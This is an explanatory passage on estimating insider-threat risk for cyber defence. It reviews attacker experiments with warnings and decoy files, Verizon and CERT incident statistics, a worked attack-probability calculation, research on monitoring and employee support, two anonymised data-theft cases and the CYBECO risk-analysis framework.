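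- **Mostly true warnings.** The model did not predict the 44% of players who went on attacking in the adaptive experiment. A version that took no notice of warnings matched them well, but the researchers built it afterwards.
- **Missing warnings.** Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, removed 30% of the warnings and added false ones in 10% of the cases that had none. The 101 players attacked less often than the model had predicted. Those who lost points without a warning seemed to become more wary of warnings, not of their absence. The researchers then made the simulated player dwell on surprising losses, and had 23% of simulated players ignore warnings.

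The main finding, that people attack far more often than the standard prediction, has held up across these studies. But the same research group ran them all with players from the same online marketplace, and it has had to add a new part to its memory model for most new situations. A defender could reasonably use the memory model as one of several models of an insider, but shouldn't treat it as a law of how insiders think.

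Caballero, Cooley and colleagues (2024) studied how to defend, in repeated games, against an adversary who learns from experience and whose reasoning is limited. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes a simulated defender with a separate model of the attacker for each of several biases, such as an exaggerated fear of loss. The defender revises the probability of each model as she observes the attacker's actions. The risks of detection in these models came from experts' estimates, which still need refining.

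### Skilled attackers

People who play online for a few dollars may reason less carefully than professional hackers. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues paid 33 skilled attackers $150 an hour to steal files from a realistic company network. Each attacker started with access to one machine on the network and could see two servers. One server had a recent security flaw, and the other had a flaw in software too old to belong on an up-to-date system. An attacker who considered how rare such software is should have suspected a trap.

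Each attacker did the task twice, once with worthless files on the suspicious server and once with about 20 extra files that resembled the target. The extra files raised the median number of interactions with that server from 40 to 104. The attackers did not steal significantly fewer of the real target files, and the extra time they spent on the trap could have been due to chance.

Experts can evidently fall for a lure, but the experiment doesn't show that faulty reasoning about probability was the cause. Scores on a standard test of that bias did not predict who spent more time on the lure. An attacker who finds files that look like the ones he wants also has a sensible reason to examine them. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the extra files themselves may account for part of the effect.

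### Loyalty, grievance and rare attacks

The instructions in the Insider Attack Game tell every player to steal, so the game can show how people respond to a warning once they have decided to attack, but not how many would decide to attack. In the data security case, the probability of an attack largely determined which defence to buy, and an attack rate of 80% among players told to steal does not help estimate that probability.

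The penalties in the game were also much smaller than those a real insider faces. A typical loss was worth about ten cents, and a player who lost points went straight on to the next attempt with the same access. An insider whom the defender identifies may lose his career or go to prison, and he will rarely get another chance. Cranford and colleagues argue that their model can handle larger stakes because it works with any payoffs. The model can do that calculation, but the experiments can't show whether a frightened person calculates in the same way.

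Players also had 100 attempts and learned each result immediately. An employee considering his first theft has no such experience and may rely on office stories about who got away with what. If he is angry about a missed promotion, he may care more about hurting the firm than about getting caught. The players had no grievances, and no colleagues who might notice a change in their behaviour or talk them out of it.

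Experiments with forecasters have a related difficulty, because the events that matter to an employer are rare. Suppose one forecast correctly puts the chance that an employee attacks in a given year at 0.25%, and another puts it at 0.5%. The second forecast would lead a firm to expect twice as many attacks, but their average Brier scores would differ by only 0.000006. Researchers would need a year of records on about 6,400 employees for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

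## What records of real cases and real use can show

A defender has to use records of real incidents to learn how many employees steal, because experiments can't measure that. The records give her a fair idea of what insiders take, why they take it and what it costs. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of an attack, because they mostly leave out attacks that failed or that nobody noticed.

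### What the incident figures count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. People inside the victim organisation played a part in 12% of the breaches, mostly through mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3.4% of the total.

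Even deliberate misuse is often not an attack. Convenience was the motive in 60% of these cases, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. Excluding the convenience cases leaves about 300 breaches, or 1.4% of the total. The insider share of the same breaches is therefore 12%, 3.4% or 1.4%, depending on the definition, and the smallest figure is the right one for a model of malicious insiders.

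Misuse made up 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report, 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. Verizon attributes some of the drop to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect malicious insiders, so the figures don't show that staff have become more honest. The share also falls when outsiders cause more breaches. If insiders cause 8 of every 100 breaches and the number of outside breaches doubles, the insider share drops to about 4% with no change in what insiders do.

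CERT, a cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders since 2001. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) reports that CERT's collection holds over 3,000 cases. The guide includes only publicly disclosed cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. The facts are therefore fairly reliable, but the authorities or the employer identified every insider in the collection, so a defender can't use it to estimate her chance of identifying an attacker. Thefts that ended in a quiet dismissal are missing too.

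The collection is more useful for motives and timing. The most common source of stress was dismissal (375 incidents), followed by resignation (245), while new financial problems appeared in only 33. A defender might reasonably pay more attention to people who are leaving. But to estimate the chance that a departing employee steals, she would also need to know how many people left and took nothing.

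In the US State of Cybercrime surveys from 2004 to 2017, between 34% and 55% of organisations had experienced an insider incident, according to the CERT presentation *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022). Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey in which 60% of organisations had at least twenty incidents a year. The surveys probably counted different things or covered different kinds of organisation.

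| Source | What it counts | Who reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches and other security incidents, by cause | Almost 100 contributing organisations | Failed, unnoticed and unreported attacks |
| CERT collection | Insider cases ending in conviction or liability | CERT researchers, from public disclosures | Unidentified insiders and cases settled in private |
| State of Cybercrime surveys | Organisations that had an insider incident | The organisations themselves | Incidents they didn't notice or admit to |

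### From an incident rate to an attack forecast

In an appendix to the Verizon report, the cyber-risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake its percentages for probabilities. Ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, but that figure covers only organisations that had a breach, detected it and reported it or had someone else report it. It is not the chance that any given organisation will suffer ransomware. To estimate the chance of an insider attack from such figures, the defender has to correct for each of these conditions.

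Suppose that 10% of firms like hers report a breach each year and that malicious insiders cause 1.4% of those breaches. Then 0.14% of firms report a malicious insider breach. If 30% of attacks succeed, and firms detect and report 20% of the successful ones, the yearly chance of an attack is:

0.0014 / (0.3 × 0.2) = 2.3%

The estimate is 0.9% if firms report half of the successful attacks, and about ten times higher, 9.3%, if they report one in twenty. Only the 1.4% comes from data, and the reporting rate is a guess.

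All three results fall in the range where random audits were the best choice in the data security case. If the defender instead used the survey figures of 34% to 55% as her chance of an attack, she would buy staff training, so the statistic she uses can change which defence she chooses. The survey figures are probably too high for this purpose, since CERT's definition of an insider threat includes accidents.

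The calculation also treats her firm as average. Suppose that 90% of firms have a 0.5% chance of an insider attack each year and the other 10% have a 20% chance. The average is about 2.5%, which is five times too high for most firms and eight times too low for the rest. Her own history can tell her which kind of firm she probably runs:

| Her firm's record | Chance that it is high-risk | Forecast for next year |
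|---|---|---|
| No record yet | 10% | 2.5% |
| Five years without an attack, if she would notice every one | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Five years without a known attack, if she would notice half | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| One attack in one year | 82% | 16.4% |

Martin-Vegue likewise calls an organisation's own history the strongest evidence for adjusting an industry figure. He also recommends looking at what hired testers find when they try to break in, and comparing the organisation's controls with those that failed elsewhere.

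A count of incidents also doesn't show how many there would have been under a different defence. The defender could estimate the starting rate of attack from the records and the effect of each defence from her model of the insider. In the earlier example of an insider with a threshold, a new defence cut the chance of attack by three-quarters. That would lower a starting rate of 2.3% to about 0.6%.

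### Whether monitoring can make an attack more likely

That example assumed that a stronger defence only makes the insider less confident, but close monitoring might also give him a reason to attack. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) argue that excessive restriction, surveillance and punishment can alienate staff and so increase the threat. They recommend balancing these measures with management that makes employees feel valued and fairly treated.

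Moore and colleagues analysed three high-profile insider incidents and surveyed people responsible for insider-threat programmes. In the incidents, the insiders' sense of support from their employer was low, though not always extremely low. In the survey, organisations whose staff felt better supported had less deliberate misbehaviour, a correlation that was statistically significant at the 95% level. Fairness at work had a somewhat weaker correlation with misbehaviour.

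The small survey covered 23 of about 90 organisations in an information-sharing group, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), a presentation of the same research. The line fitted to their answers had a slope of −1, so each extra point on the support scale went with one point less on the misbehaviour scale.

This is weak evidence about causes. The organisations that didn't reply may differ from those that did, and people who run insider-threat programmes may not know how supported their colleagues feel. A firm that has suffered several thefts may also become stricter and less generous, which would produce the same correlation. Moore and colleagues accept that they can't generalise from the survey and that further research is needed to establish whether the relationship is causal. The correlation also concerns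 support rather than monitoring, and a firm can monitor its staff closely while treating them well.

*Autonomous Motivation and Information Security Policy Compliance*, a survey of 261 employees, comes closer to testing harsh deterrence. Employees who were satisfied with their jobs felt more responsible for security, and those who felt responsible complied better with security rules. Severe deterrence weakened the link between job satisfaction and feeling responsible. This is some reason to keep punishments moderate, but following security rules is very different from deciding whether to steal.

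Later work from CERT makes stronger claims than these studies justify. Osterritter's slides describe supportive management as "shown to reduce insider misbehavior" and warn that control and punishment alone can worsen the threat. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends flexible work, fair pay and constructive supervision to reduce disgruntlement. These measures are sensible and may also improve job performance, but their effect on the rate of theft is still uncertain.

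A defender can allow for resentment without knowing how common it is. Suppose that 2% of staff bear a grudge and that monitoring cuts each one's chance of attacking from 12.5% to about 3%. Monitoring would then increase the overall chance of attack only if it raised the share of staff with a grudge above 8%. If it cut each one's chance only to 10%, a rise in that share from 2% to 2.5% would cancel the benefit. Monitoring is therefore most likely to increase the risk when it irritates everyone but deters few. The culture model can include such effects, but none of these studies provides the probabilities it needs.

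### A theft of trading data

Osterritter describes several anonymised cases from CERT's collection. One of them, at a financial firm, fits the five steps of the model fairly well:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Initial defence (d1) | The firm had network security controls and policies on removing data, encryption and passwords. |
| Attack (a) | An insider with authorised access to trading data planned to start his own firm or join a competitor. He installed several virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one) to send data out. He also copied files to removable drives and sent data to his personal email. |
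| Outcome (s) | He got round the controls, and the firm suffered more than $1 million in damages. |
| Detection (e) | The IT department noticed unusual numbers of files on his machine and unusual transfers from it. |
| Follow-up response (d2) | IT staff, managers and lawyers confronted him, and the firm carried out a forensic analysis. |

An expert could have foreseen the motive, since trading data is valuable to a competitor and the insider had access to it. She could also have estimated the probability of a large theft without knowing how he would do it. But she probably could not have predicted his use of virtual machines. If the controls couldn't stop them, she would probably have underestimated the chance that a large theft would succeed.

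The insider tried to erase several hard drives and have an accomplice dispose of them, another move that the model leaves out. The firm eventually won $750,000 in restitution, less than its losses. Before she knew about the accomplice, a defender using the one-round model would have had to include the risk of destroyed evidence in her utility for confronting the insider.

Detection can be even harder to forecast. In another of Osterritter's cases, a computer engineer on medical leave downloaded company documents from abroad and took a job with a foreign firm. After the engineer returned to work, security cameras filmed them removing two large bags of documents. The engineer resigned the next day and then came back to download more. The engineer was arrested only after a random airport search, just before boarding a flight out of the United States with trade secrets worth $600 million.

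An expert estimating the probability of identification would have considered the cameras and access logs, but probably not airport security. The case also shows that chance affects which thefts are recorded. If airport security had searched a different passenger, this theft might never have entered CERT's collection.

### The method in use

In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, which came out of the European research project CYBECO, Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) tried to bring ARA closer to everyday security planning. They wanted an alternative to risk matrices, which rate each threat by likelihood and severity but can give very different risks the same rating. Their framework covers accidents, deliberate attacks and insurance in one calculation.

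Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate their model with a Spanish company that has 60 staff and 90 computers. The company chooses among 40 combinations of security controls and four insurance options, including no insurance. It faces fires, computer viruses and a competitor who may flood its website with traffic to take it offline. They mention that an attacker might also encourage insiders to misbehave, but they leave this out of the model.

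The inputs differ greatly in quality. For fires, Rios Insua and colleagues used records from the city of Vitoria, which had 147 industrial fires over five years. The yearly counts of industrial buildings add up to 6,467, so each building's yearly chance of a fire is about 2.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. For the chance that someone identifies the competitor after an attack, they had to rely on experts, who put it at 0.2%. The distribution around that figure has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, or 70% of the estimate. The fire data are useful because the city counted all the buildings, including those that didn't burn, whereas an employer has no comparable count of insiders who did and didn't attack.

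The company supplied information about its attitude to losses. Rios Insua and colleagues describe it as risk-averse, but their utility function is risk-seeking. Under that function, a certain loss of €2.66 million is as bad as a 50% chance of losing €7 million. The gamble costs €3.5 million on average, and a risk-averse company would accept a larger certain loss than that to avoid it. The mistake makes insurance look less attractive than it should, so a company using the framework as a template would need to correct the function.

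To check ARA in practice, an organisation would have to write down its attack forecast and compare it with what happened later. The data security case can't provide this test because its inputs are invented. Rios Insua and colleagues simplified their case and masked the company's data for confidentiality, so nobody can compare the published forecast with the company's later experience either.

One organisation could learn very little from such a comparison on its own, because it would take about 300 yearly records to tell a 2% chance of attack from a 4% one with reasonable confidence. A group of 90 organisations, about as many as Moore and colleagues surveyed, could collect that many records in a little over three years. Its members would have to share their forecasts and their incidents, including embarrassing ones, and the comparison would still miss any attack that nobody noticed.
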